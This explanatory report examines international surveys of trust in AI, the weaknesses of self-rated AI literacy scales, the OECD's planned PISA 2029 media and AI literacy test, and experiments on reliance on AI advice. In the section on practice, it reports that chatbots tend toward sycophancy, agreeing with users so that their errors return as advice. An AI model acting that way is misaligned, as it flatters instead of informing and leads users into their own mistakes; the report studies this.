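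The paper interprets this as substitution, in which people turn to AI because they do not trust the humans and institutions around them. A citizen who expects an official to ask for a bribe might well prefer a machine. But China and Norway, which usually score high on trust in other people, also trust AI more than the average country does. In the Ipsos survey, Indians trusted AI more than Americans, Japanese or South Koreans did, and also expressed far more trust that people would not discriminate. Substitution would predict the opposite, though the question about people was a different one.

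### What correlations between countries can show

Rich countries tend to be more democratic than poor ones, and their people tend to be older and to trust each other more. These characteristics go together so closely that researchers cannot tell from about 40 countries which of them matters for trust in AI. If trust in other people were linked to trust in AI only through democracy, the correlation between the two kinds of trust would be the product of their correlations with democracy. Democracy correlates with trust in AI at −0.69. If it correlated with trust in other people at 0.5, the product would be −0.345, almost exactly the correlation found in the 38-country study.

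Adding controls helps only up to a point. The fullest model by Kiss and Rosa-García has 11 predictors for 47 countries, or about four countries per predictor. They acknowledge that the number of countries limits how many controls they can add. Even 47 overstates the number of independent observations, because neighbours such as Australia and New Zealand share so much history.

A correlation between countries can also have the opposite sign from the correlation between people within each country. Suppose that in each of two countries, people who trust others are 10 percentage points more likely to trust AI.

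| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust others | 20% | 60% |
| Of these, trust AI | 70% | 40% |
| Of the rest, trust AI | 60% | 30% |
| Trust AI overall | 62% | 36% |

Country A has less trust in people and more trust in AI, as the substitution theory predicts, but nobody in either country is substituting trust in AI for trust in people. People in A favour AI more for some other reason, which could be anything from the economy to how the survey company recruited them.

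The last possibility is serious because all of these studies use the Melbourne averages. If online panels overstate trust in poorer and less democratic countries, or if the scale is not comparable between countries, every study will find that poverty and autocracy are associated with higher trust in AI.

### Can high trust in emerging economies be well calibrated?

An AI of the same accuracy is more useful to people who have no good alternative. Suppose a program makes the right diagnosis 75% of the time. A patient who would otherwise guess, and be right 40% of the time, gains a lot by relying on it, while a patient whose doctor is right 90% of the time would do better to see the doctor. Both patients could understand the program perfectly and still differ in their willingness to rely on it. Gillespie and colleagues likewise suggest that AI may seem more beneficial in emerging economies because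 it fills gaps, such as a shortage of medical professionals.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the ranking that Nigerians are gullible, and it probably explains some of the gap. But it predicts a difference only in willingness to rely on AI, because lacking a doctor gives someone no reason to think that a program makes fewer mistakes. In the Melbourne data, beliefs about accuracy differ too. In Egypt, 83% of people said that AI systems are accurate and provide a helpful service, while in Finland only half called the service helpful. The samples from emerging economies also consist largely of urban graduates, who are less likely than others in their countries to live far from a clinic.

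Another reply is that people in different countries are judging different systems, with different safeguards. Someone asked about AI in hiring may think of what local employers do, and low trust could then be justified. Australia and the Netherlands, which both average 3.6, are examples of places where people may have good reason for distrust. In Australia, an automated scheme known as Robodebt unlawfully demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk scores. Neither system was a chatbot, so a chatbot's test scores wouldn't give respondents who remember these cases a reason to trust such systems.

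The survey's question about safeguards supports this reply less than one might expect. Nigerians rated the adequacy of their AI laws and regulations at 5.2 out of 7. Finns gave theirs 3.3, although the EU's AI Act had already come into force in Finland. Most respondents did not know of any law or policy that applied to AI. Gillespie and colleagues found no difference in perceived adequacy between countries under the Act and other advanced economies, but the Act's first obligations took effect only after the survey had ended. The ratings could therefore reflect little about the Act beyond its existence, and probably reflected people's general view of their government or of AI.

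But that general view may itself be evidence. Few people can test a diagnostic program, so it makes sense for them to judge it by the hospital that uses it and the regulator that approved it. If those institutions have served them well, they can reasonably trust the program. However, people's trust in institutions is not always a good guide to their quality. Australians and the Dutch know about their scandals because courts, journalists and public inquiries exposed them. A government that suppresses such reports could run equally bad systems and keep its citizens' trust, so the lower scores in democracies may partly reflect better information about failures rather than more failures.

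## What do AI literacy scores measure?

Nearly all AI literacy rankings compare countries by how much people think they know about AI systems, rather than how much they actually know. Whether people can judge an AI system by its record depends partly on their actual knowledge.

Pew's question about how much people have heard or read about AI comes closest to measuring a plain fact. But it measures exposure rather than knowledge, since someone can hear about AI on the news every evening without learning how a chatbot produces an answer. Ipsos has for several years asked people whether they have a good understanding of what artificial intelligence is, and about two-thirds usually say yes. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as a good understanding, so an engineer who is aware of the gaps in her knowledge might say no even though someone who has seen a few films might say yes.

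Gillespie and colleagues use two longer scales. The first, for knowledge, has four items answered from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a very large extent"). Respondents rate how far they feel they know about AI, feel informed about its uses, think they can tell when something uses it, and feel they have the skills and knowledge to use AI tools appropriately. The second scale, which they call efficacy, has six statements that begin "I can", rated from 1 to 7. Three are about using AI effectively, such as choosing the right tool for a task or communicating well with AI, and three are about using it responsibly, such as spotting ethical problems. More than half of respondents (55%) agreed that they can evaluate the accuracy of AI responses, but people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were rather bad at this.

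The two scales do not rank countries in the same way.

| Country | Self-rated knowledge (out of 5) | Self-rated efficacy (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| South Korea | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Portugal | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Netherlands | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Japan | 2.0 | 4.1 |

Chileans and South Koreans report the same knowledge of AI, but Chileans are much more confident that they can use it. Practice may explain the difference, since 72% of Chileans use AI regularly, compared with 61% of South Koreans. But practice cannot explain why the Portuguese are much more confident than the Dutch and no more knowledgeable, unless it builds confidence without knowledge. A habit of agreeing with statements may also raise efficacy scores without raising knowledge scores, because only the efficacy items ask people to agree or disagree.

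Gillespie and colleagues write that self-reported AI knowledge rose between 2022 and 2024 in Estonia, Brazil, China and South Africa, but their table shows a fall in China, from 3.5 to 3.1. The four largest rises in the table are in Estonia (0.7 points), Brazil (0.5), the Netherlands (0.4) and South Africa (0.3), so "China" in the text is probably a mistake for "the Netherlands". The table is the better source to cite, and it does not support the claim that AI knowledge grew in China.

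### Three questions with the same answer

The Melbourne survey's only test of what people know is the small one on which emerging economies scored 70% and advanced economies 61%. Respondents said whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI, answering yes, no or don't know. They did worst on social media, where 47% did not know that it uses AI, although 90% use it.

The right answer to all three questions is yes, so a respondent who says yes to everything gets full marks. Suppose a share *k* of people know the answer, and a share *y* of the others say yes anyway. Then

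share right = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *y*.

If 40% of people know the answer in both groups of countries, and the rest say yes half the time in emerging economies and 35% of the time in advanced ones, the results are 70% and 61%, the same as the published figures. Knowledge may well differ between the groups, but the check cannot separate that difference from a tendency to say yes. Including a few technologies that do not use AI, such as a pocket calculator, would have made it possible to tell them apart.

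The published data allow a comparison between this check and the self-ratings for the 17 countries in both the 2022 and 2024 surveys. (The relevant column is headed "awareness", but its figures must be the share of people who were unaware, because they run from 23% in India to 47% in Japan.) Self-rated knowledge and the share of right answers correlate at about 0.66 across the 17 countries, but nearly all of that correlation comes from Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Among the other 13 countries, all advanced economies, the correlation is about 0.12. Thirteen countries are too few to rule out a link, but a government in Europe could not infer much about its people's knowledge from its position in the self-rated table. In the four emerging economies, a habit of agreeing and a sample full of graduates could raise both figures.

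### Tests with right and wrong answers

Few scales test AI literacy directly, and those that do are recent. Lintner's *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (2024) found 16 validated scales, of which 13 relied on self-report and three tested performance. Nobody had checked whether any of the 16 worked the same way in different cultures.

Hornberger, Bewersdorff and Nerdel published one of the three tests in 2023, for university students in Germany. It consists almost entirely of multiple-choice questions and follows a well-known list of AI competencies by the researchers Duri Long and Brian Magerko, which covers matters such as how machines learn from data and where they fail. To take a made-up question of this type:

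*A company trains a program on its past hiring decisions, which favoured men. What will the program most probably do?*

- *(a) Correct the imbalance, because it has no prejudices.*
- *(b) Favour men, because it learns the pattern in the data.*
- *(c) Choose at random.*

A respondent who merely feels informed about AI could easily choose (a).

The GLAT, or Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test, by Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), has 20 multiple-choice questions about generative AI. A question in its style might ask why a chatbot would cite an article that no library holds. The researchers gave the test to 355 students and fitted a model in which the chance of a right answer to a question is

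*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the student's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With *a* at 1, a student one unit above it has a 73% chance. With a model like this, researchers can also test for measurement invariance between countries.

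GLAT scores predicted how well students did on chatbot-assisted tasks better than the students' own ratings of their ChatGPT skills did. This is useful evidence because a multiple-choice test could easily have measured knowledge that has no bearing on how well people use chatbots.

Self-ratings are weak measures of ability in other fields too. In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses covering abilities from academic work to sport, and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's self-ratings and their performance. At that level, about 59% of people in the top half by self-rating would also be in the top half by performance, compared with 50% by chance. Self-ratings of AI skill may be somewhat more or less accurate, but they are unlikely to be much more accurate, because chatbot users often get no feedback on their mistakes.

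Hornberger, Bewersdorff, Schiff and Nerdel (2025) come closest to an international ranking by test results. They gave the German test to 1,465 students in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and judged from a model of the same family that it worked in all three countries. German students tended to score highest, while American students were the most confident in their own abilities with AI. The Melbourne self-ratings also put Americans ahead of Germans, at 4.4 and 4.0 for efficacy. Students are not the general public, and a test that Germans wrote for German universities may suit German students a little better. Still, this is the only direct comparison of its kind, and the countries rank differently on knowledge than on confidence.

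### Familiarity with things that do not exist

Some people rate themselves highly on knowledge they cannot have. Psychologists call this overclaiming, and detect it by adding invented terms to a list of real ones. In its 2012 PISA assessment, the OECD asked pupils how familiar they were with 16 mathematical concepts, including three invented ones, "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction". In 2019, Jerrim, Parker and Shure analysed the answers of some 40,000 pupils in English-speaking countries. Boys claimed to know the invented concepts more often than girls did, and North Americans more often than the Irish or the Scots. Pupils who overclaimed also expressed more confidence in their abilities generally.

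Overclaiming isn't always dishonest. A pupil who has met "proper fractions" may sincerely believe he has met "proper numbers". Researchers can use the invented terms to correct the ratings. Suppose people in country A rate their familiarity with real AI terms at 4.0 out of 5 and with invented ones at 3.0, while people in country B give 3.4 and 1.6. A scores higher on the usual self-rating, but the gap between real and invented terms is 1.0 point in A and 1.8 in B, so people in B are better at telling what they know from what they don't. The OECD published a version of its 2012 index with this sort of correction. The Melbourne scales have no invented terms, so researchers can't correct them this way.

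School surveys show how far confidence and skill can diverge between countries. In the 2003 round of TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, 39% of American 13- and 14-year-olds were highly confident in their mathematics, compared with 6% of South Koreans. The Americans averaged 504 points and the South Koreans 589. Yet Tom Loveless of the Brookings Institution pointed out in 2006 that, within each country, confident pupils scored higher than their unconfident classmates. Both findings make sense if pupils judge themselves against the people around them, since a good pupil in a class of excellent ones will then think she is mediocre. Self-ratings can therefore be a fair guide to which pupils in a school are better at mathematics but a poor guide to which countries are.

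Adults who rate their own knowledge of AI in a survey presumably compare themselves with people they know. A Nigerian graduate may compare herself with relatives who have never used a chatbot, while a programmer in Helsinki may compare himself with the rest of his team.

### Japan's low opinion of itself

Japan has the lowest self-rated AI knowledge of the 47 countries in the Melbourne study, at 2.0 out of 5. Yet in the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, which tested adults in 31 countries and economies, Japan came second to Finland in literacy and numeracy and tied with it for first in problem-solving. Finland's self-rated AI knowledge is also among the lowest, at 2.2. Chile came last in the OECD's tests, but Chileans rate their AI knowledge much higher than Finns and Japanese people rate theirs.

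The adult skills survey tests whether people can understand texts, work with numbers and adapt when a problem changes. Japan's results on it rule out reading the country's 2.0 as a sign that the Japanese would be unable to learn about AI or follow an explanation of it. They don't show that the Japanese know a great deal about AI and are too modest to say so, because none of the skills tested requires knowing what a language model is.

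Some evidence also suggests that modesty is not the full explanation. Japan did worst of the 17 countries on the check with the three technologies, with only 53% of answers right. AI use there is fairly low (50% of people), and few people have any training (21%). Perhaps the Japanese know less about AI than others and report it accurately. Or they may have chosen "don't know" where an equally uncertain Indian would have guessed yes, as one would expect from older research on Japanese answering habits. Only a proper test of AI knowledge could show which explanation is right, and none has yet covered representative samples of the two countries.

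### The plan for PISA 2029

The OECD intends to fill this gap for 15-year-olds. Its plan is in Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, the first draft of a framework for PISA's test of media and artificial intelligence literacy, or MAIL. The draft defines MAIL as the competences pupils need to engage "effectively, ethically and responsibly" with digital content, media platforms and AI systems. It divides them into five:

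- **Access and use**: finding and organising content, and prompting AI tools.
- **Analyse and evaluate**: judging the purpose, bias and credibility of what people or machines have produced.
- **Create**: making content suited to a purpose and an audience.
- **Participate and collaborate**: working with others online.
- **Reflect and act ethically and responsibly**: considering accountability, fairness and respect in all of the above.

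The draft recommends spending a quarter of the testing time on evaluating, a quarter on creating, and the other half on the remaining three.

Some questions will be short and mostly multiple-choice. The longer ones will put pupils in a simulated computer desktop. In the draft's example, the pupil is a journalist whose manager sends a trending news story over chat and asks whether it is true. The pupil opens the story, searches for keywords in a simulated browser, chooses among the results and reads about the people behind each site. The pupil then reports whether the story is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, with links to at least one source and the relevant evidence. Afterwards, the pupil might have to write a social media post with the help of a simulated AI system.

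PISA 2029 will provide far better evidence than surveys that ask people whether they can evaluate information. Its sampling is also better. The OECD's *First Draft PISA 2029 Technical Standards* (2026) require at least 6,300 pupils from at least 170 schools in most countries. Samples must be drawn at random, and countries must investigate possible bias if too few schools or pupils take part. ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run PISA 2029, expects more than 90 countries and economies to participate. However, the results will describe 15-year-olds at school, while the trust rankings describe adults.

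The plans for the MAIL test are not final. *Shaping Future Success* (Piacentini, 2025) describes an hour of MAIL tasks for each pupil, and the slides of the *PISA 2029 Media and AI Literacy Assessment* add a six-minute questionnaire. But the draft standards put reading, mathematics, science and MAIL together in a two-hour test, with roughly equal time for each in larger countries. Pupils there would spend an average of half an hour on MAIL, so if the MAIL tasks take an hour, only about half the pupils can sit them. A field trial will follow in 2028 and the main test in 2029, according to The Educator's *World’s biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy*. Results will probably not appear before 2030.

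The IEA, which runs TIMSS and other school studies, may test AI literacy before PISA does. It plans to include AI-related tasks for all participants in its 2028 study of computer and information literacy among 13- and 14-year-olds (IEA, 2025).

### How much of it is about AI?

MAIL tests media literacy and AI literacy together, though newspapers may report it as a test of AI literacy alone. The draft lists 15 examples of tasks, and only three have AI in their titles. Several of the others involve AI, for instance through a news feed that an algorithm has chosen. But in "Digital Declutter" pupils sort files into folders, and in "Give Feedback" they respond constructively to a classmate. A country could rank high on MAIL because its pupils are good at organising files, communicating online and checking sources, even if their grasp of AI is ordinary.

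A country could also rank high because its pupils read well. The journalist task requires a lot of reading under time pressure, and Vargas-Madriz and colleagues accept that pupils must be fluent readers to do well at MAIL. They also list unfamiliar software and ambiguous instructions among the things that will make some tasks harder than others. A pupil who has never used a desktop computer may struggle with the windows and tabs before reaching the question of credibility. The OECD will be able to investigate the effect of reading ability, because reading is the main subject of PISA 2029. If countries' MAIL scores follow their reading scores very closely, the new test will have added little to a ranking.

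The draft standards require two independent translations of the questions and accompanying texts, and forbid national teams to use machine translation. But they exempt MAIL's simulated online environment from the second translation. This is harmless for a button marked "Send", but it would matter if the exemption covered any of the simulated web pages. People recognise fraudulent sites partly by their clumsy wording, so a careless translation could make a legitimate page look fraudulent.

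The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), known as the AI Literacy Framework, sets out what primary and secondary pupils should learn about AI. According to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, it has 19 competences in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced expectations. For example, younger pupils learn to judge whether to accept, revise or reject an AI's output by comparing its solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher has shown them. Older pupils check several AI accounts of a historical event against reliable sources and argue for the one they would use.

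The test overlaps with the framework but does not cover all of it. The MAIL draft drew on an earlier version of the framework. The Commission and the OECD published the final version in June 2026, four months after Media and Learning's *OECD releases first draft of the PISA 2029 MAIL Assessment Framework* (2026) announced the draft. Piacentini explains that the test will leave out how training data and design decisions shape an AI system, because these are hard to capture in a large-scale assessment. That excludes much of the framework's fourth area, and arguably the part that most distinguishes knowing about AI from being sensible online.

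The competence closest to calibrated trust is accepting, revising or rejecting AI outputs. A test could score it the way researchers score reliance on advice, by counting how many right and how many wrong outputs pupils accept. The MAIL draft does not propose these two scores, although they would be the first international figures on whether people rely on AI when they should.

### Right answers that expire

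The correct answer to a question about AI can change between when the question is written and when pupils take the test. ChatGPT could not search the web in early 2023, but it could by the end of that year. In December 2025 Piacentini wrote that humans still did better than AI on PISA's mathematics questions, but they no longer do. MAIL will test pupils in 2029 on questions that have to be written in 2026 and 2027, and the draft's examples of AI tools include image generators that those pupils may never have heard of.

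| Task in the MAIL draft | What should still hold in 2029 | What may not |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a news story | Comparing a claim with independent sources | Searching by keyword and choosing from a list of links |
| Spotting AI images | Asking who published an image and why | Looking for visible flaws |
| Deciding whether to use AI | Asking what one would learn by doing the work oneself | Which jobs AI does badly |
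| Privacy settings | Knowing that a service may keep and reuse data | Where to find the settings |

The middle column is mostly common sense about evidence and motives, much of which predates AI. A test confined to it could stay valid for years, but would be hard to distinguish from a media literacy test. The more a question depends on how AI works now, the more it measures AI literacy specifically, and the sooner it goes out of date. The field trial can remove questions that are out of date by 2028, but not those that become outdated in the final year before the test.

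Spotting AI images is probably the most fragile of these tasks. Pupils who do well on images with flaws that current systems no longer produce have shown that they remember older systems, and nobody can identify a flawless AI image just by looking. The draft also asks pupils to explain their choice. A pupil who answers that the picture alone isn't enough to tell, and that one should find out where it came from, would deserve full marks.

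Simulated chatbots raise a similar problem, because scores are comparable only if every pupil faces much the same system. The developers will therefore have to restrict or script the chatbot's answers in advance. A pupil used to a much more capable assistant might trust the simulated one too much, and lose marks for a habit that works well with the assistant she uses at home.

The test also will not show whether a country is improving. PISA chooses a new "innovative domain" for each round, and MAIL is the one for 2029, so each country will get only one score unless the OECD decides to repeat the test.

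### Whose judgement is the right one?

The MAIL draft describes low, intermediate and high performance for each competence, but has no marking scheme yet. One will be easy to write for some tasks, such as judging whether a news story is accurate, because each answer is right or wrong. Even there, the mixture of questions matters, as it did with Melbourne's three technologies. If eight of ten stories are false, a pupil who cynically rejects them all scores 80%. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues want pupils to approach media with "a healthy dose of skepticism", and only pupils' answers on true stories can show whether they are too skeptical.

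Other tasks have no answer that everyone would accept. In "To Use AI or Not?", pupils read about several situations, such as practising a concept or a conversation, and say which ones they would use a chatbot for. A shy pupil might benefit from rehearsing a difficult talk with a chatbot, and another might use it to avoid talking to anyone. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026), which announces the AI Literacy Framework, notes that refusing to use AI can be a responsible and informed choice. If so, examiners cannot mark the choice itself. They can mark the reasons for it, but those marks will partly reflect how well pupils write.

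At the highest level of "participate and collaborate", pupils attempt to promote "transparency, inclusivity, and social justice" online. This is a political ideal as well as a skill, though one many people would be glad to see 15-year-olds pursue. A pupil who moderates a heated discussion very well but doesn't wish to promote anything would seem to fall short of the top level. According to the draft, values such as privacy, openness and efficiency can conflict, and acting responsibly depends more on balancing them than on following rules, but examiners still have to decide which balances earn marks.

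Some of the facts that count as AI literacy are disputed. Under the AI Literacy Framework, pupils at the basic level should know that AI "lacks authentic context or understanding", and in one classroom activity they explain why phrases such as "AI understands" are misleading. Many philosophers and computer scientists would agree, but others think that a system understands a text, in at least one ordinary sense of the word, if it can explain the text, answer new questions about it and find the errors in it. A pupil who takes the second view would get a multiple-choice question on this wrong, even though she may know more about the subject than a pupil who has learned the framework's statement.

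For written answers, the OECD trains representatives from each country, who then train that country's markers. This should keep marking fairly consistent within a country, but it is harder to ensure that markers in Seoul and Stockholm agree on what counts as "constructive" feedback to a classmate. The field trial will identify questions that pupils in some countries find unexpectedly hard, and the OECD can drop them. That would make the scores more comparable, but it would also limit the test to judgements about AI on which more than 90 education systems already agree.

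## Does AI literacy raise trust, lower it or make it more accurate?

In the Melbourne survey, people with AI training report trusting AI more, knowing more about it and using it more. Gillespie and colleagues treat AI literacy as one path to trust. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies that seem to contradict this, because people who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it. Few people expect that result. Tully and colleagues asked 36 executives of a European insurance company whether they would aim AI products at customers who know more or less about AI, and all 36 chose those who know more.

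### Seven studies of knowledge and receptivity

Six of the seven studies tested literacy with 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions. "Receptivity" means an inclination to use AI, which the studies measured in several ways. The table covers the six studies that each have a single overall result. The correlations are calculated from the published *t* statistics and degrees of freedom, using *r* = *t* / √(*t*² + df).

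| Participants | Measure of literacy | Measure of receptivity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Index of AI "talent" | Agreement with four Ipsos statements | −0.60 |
| 234 students | 25-question test | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | 17-question test | Use of AI tools in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 Americans | 25-question test | Preference for AI over a person, five tasks | −0.32 |
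| 1,000 online participants | 17-question test | The four Ipsos statements | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | 25-question test | Preference for AI over a person, 26 tasks | −0.19 |

The comparison of countries has the largest correlation but is the weakest evidence. The talent index counts things such as AI job titles, programming activity and online coursework, so a country with many AI engineers scores high even if most other people there know little about AI. On average, a country with twice another's talent score has receptivity about six percentage points lower, or under four after controlling for the UN's Human Development Index. The Ipsos survey, from late 2021, was also conducted online, which makes its samples less representative in poorer countries.

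The studies of individuals are better evidence, though the effects are modest. Among the 1,006 Americans, who were representative on age, gender, ethnicity and region, preference for AI was about 0.1 points lower on a seven-point scale for each additional right answer. On average, someone with 18 right answers would score about half a point lower than someone with 13.

Tully and colleagues think that people who know little about AI find it more magical and feel more awe at what it does. Their last study gives this some support. People with more knowledge were less keen on AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, but keener on it for tasks that seem to need only abilities that machines share, such as calculation. Magic is probably not the full explanation, because it accounted for only about 10% to 30% of the link between literacy and receptivity in the American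 sample.

Careless answers could also explain some of the link. The 401 online workers averaged about 1.8 on a five-point scale of past use, which is between "never" and "once or twice". Someone who clicked at random would average 3 and get most of the test wrong, and would therefore look like a heavy user who knows little about AI. However, the researchers removed people who failed an attention check, and the link remained after they controlled for general knowledge, on which a random clicker would also do badly.

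### How far the findings conflict

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams measured different things. The Melbourne team used self-ratings, which are only loosely related to tested ability, so people who rate their own AI literacy highly can trust AI more even if people who know more about AI want it less.

Wanting to use AI is also different from trusting it. A programmer may think that AI is good at writing stories and still prefer to read one by a person. The fifth study in the table is the closest to a trust survey, because one of the Ipsos statements is about trusting companies that use AI. The link with literacy nearly disappears in that study, but people who knew more still thought AI more capable (a correlation of about 0.15) and feared it less. Those beliefs are close to what the Melbourne team calls perceived trustworthiness, and tested knowledge is related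 to them in the same direction as self-reported knowledge.

The two studies do differ on use. Trained people in the Melbourne survey use AI more, while the online workers who did best on Tully and colleagues' test had used it less. The studies covered different tools, as Tully and colleagues asked about image generators, website designers and sleep apps as well as chatbots. Training may also give people access to AI at work, or people who already use AI may seek training.

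Neither team checked people's answers against a system's performance, so these findings don't show whether literate people trust AI more accurately.

### Do literate people know when the AI is wrong?

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 246 people in the United States had to consult ChatGPT on each of 20 logic problems from the law school admission test. On average they solved 13.0 and thought they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, and an earlier sample without AI averaged 9.5.

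People who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. The claim that literacy makes self-assessment worse comes from this result, but the correlation was only 0.21, so claimed technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the literacy questionnaire, on critical appraisal and practical application, had no significant link with overestimation. Participants also rated their own literacy, so the result may show only that people who are confident about AI are confident about their scores.

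For reliance, it matters more whether people were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. They were only slightly surer, with an average confidence of 82 out of 100 when right and 77 when wrong. No part of the literacy questionnaire was significantly linked to how well people told their right answers from their wrong ones.

Nor did experience with the problems help. Participants guessed beforehand that ChatGPT alone would solve 16.5 of the 20, and afterwards they guessed 17.7, which was further from the truth. (A few people must have given impossible answers above 20, which inflates both averages.)

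HIIT, a Finnish research institute, announced the study under the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which overstates the finding. In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues promised 452 people a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores and gave about half of them ChatGPT. The group with ChatGPT scored considerably higher, but it overestimated its score by 3.8 problems, about as much as the 3.9 problems in the group without it.

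### Employees who don't check

Two in three employees have relied on AI output without evaluating it. Gillespie and colleagues describe these employees as complacent and suggest that poor training, guidance and governance may contribute, which gives them a practical reason to want more literacy. In organisations that use AI, only about half of employees in advanced economies say their employer offers training in responsible AI. Over half of employees also avoid revealing when they have used AI, so managers cannot tell which work needs checking.

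The researchers therefore urge employers to invest in literacy "to promote critical engagement with AI tools". That aim is in tension with using literacy to raise trust, because a course that taught employees to check AI output more could easily make them less willing to rely on AI, and so lower their trust score. The course could both raise trust and reduce carelessness only if employees learned which output to rely on.

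*From AI literacy to cognitive AI safety* (2026) reports that highly AI-literate users check AI answers selectively, depending on the stakes, their familiarity with the subject, their personal accountability and the effort involved. Effort is a poor guide to what needs checking, because mistakes may also be harder to notice in answers that are hard to check.

### Teaching people how AI works

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) looked separately at how students handled right and wrong advice. They randomly assigned 19 of 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All 36 then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles, four right and four wrong.

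| | Introduction only | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56% | 49% |
| Difference | 25 points | 14 points |

The full text made students significantly less likely to follow correct advice. They also followed wrong advice less often, but that fall was smaller and could easily be due to chance. So the text seems to have made them warier of ChatGPT in general, but no better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. Yet these students were more likely to say that they now knew how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, so the text would have looked successful if literacy had been measured by self-report.

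The design probably exaggerates the harm. Students who declined ChatGPT's answer had to choose from the remaining options, which no longer included it. When ChatGPT was right, a student who declined because she wanted to solve the puzzle herself counted as rejecting right advice, and couldn't give the right answer even if she found it. The sample is also tiny. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error.

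### Practice

A longer course with practice did better in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026). In a French school, 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop, and 40 did not. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. In small groups, pupils then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

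Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of them left out important information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of these poor prompts, compared with 67% in the other group, and accepted good prompts almost as often as the others. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other group. They also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

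That is closer to selective trust than anything in the Estonian experiment. But the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Pupils' ratings of their own attitudes and knowledge did not robustly predict how they behaved.

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy, so a user's mistake can return as the chatbot's advice. Better prompting only partly fixes this. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Participants did this before and after training in prompting, which was either general or focused on sycophancy. The training made the assistant less likely to copy people's wrong rankings directly,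 but their errors still ended up in its advice.

### Feedback on errors

The clearest evidence for feedback comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth conversation tested how persuasive it had become.

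When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ reliably. People did not work out from the conversations alone that a chatbot had been wrong every time.

However, the feedback helped people judge how reliable the chatbot was overall (calibration, in Lee and See's terms) but did little to help them judge particular answers (resolution). True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already confident of their own answer. A chatbot with a perfect record could also talk people out of a correct answer in the fifth conversation.

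*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people in which feedback on their own thinking reduced how much they handed over to an AI assistant. The feedback did not significantly change how accurately they predicted their own test scores.

### Warnings

Warnings cost less than courses. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested them. In the first, 175 students diagnosed an imaginary disease from pictures of dark and light cells. A simulated AI advised them on 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all of which had 40% dark cells. The researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure.

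In the second half of the AI-assisted pictures, students who had read "20% wrong" followed wrong advice significantly less often than students given no figure. They did not differ significantly from students who had read "80% correct", so the negative wording may not matter much.

The students' beliefs about the AI poorly predicted their behaviour. Those given no figure for its accuracy came closest to its true error rate, estimating 22% when it was 17%, but they followed the most wrong advice. The group warned of a 20% error rate estimated 27%, and the group told "80% correct" estimated 35%. A survey that ranked the groups by the accuracy of these estimates would have put the least careful group first.

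A general warning about errors and bias also helped in the second experiment. In the third, people who were warned and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI. The main measure in these experiments covers only pictures the AI got wrong, so it can't show whether warnings also made people reject good advice, as the Estonian text did.

A warning should be more useful if it says where the system fails. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people were less likely to rely too much on an AI after reading a short explanation that it performed worse on unfamiliar data. For example, an accountant who knows that a program misreads handwritten receipts can check those and accept the rest.

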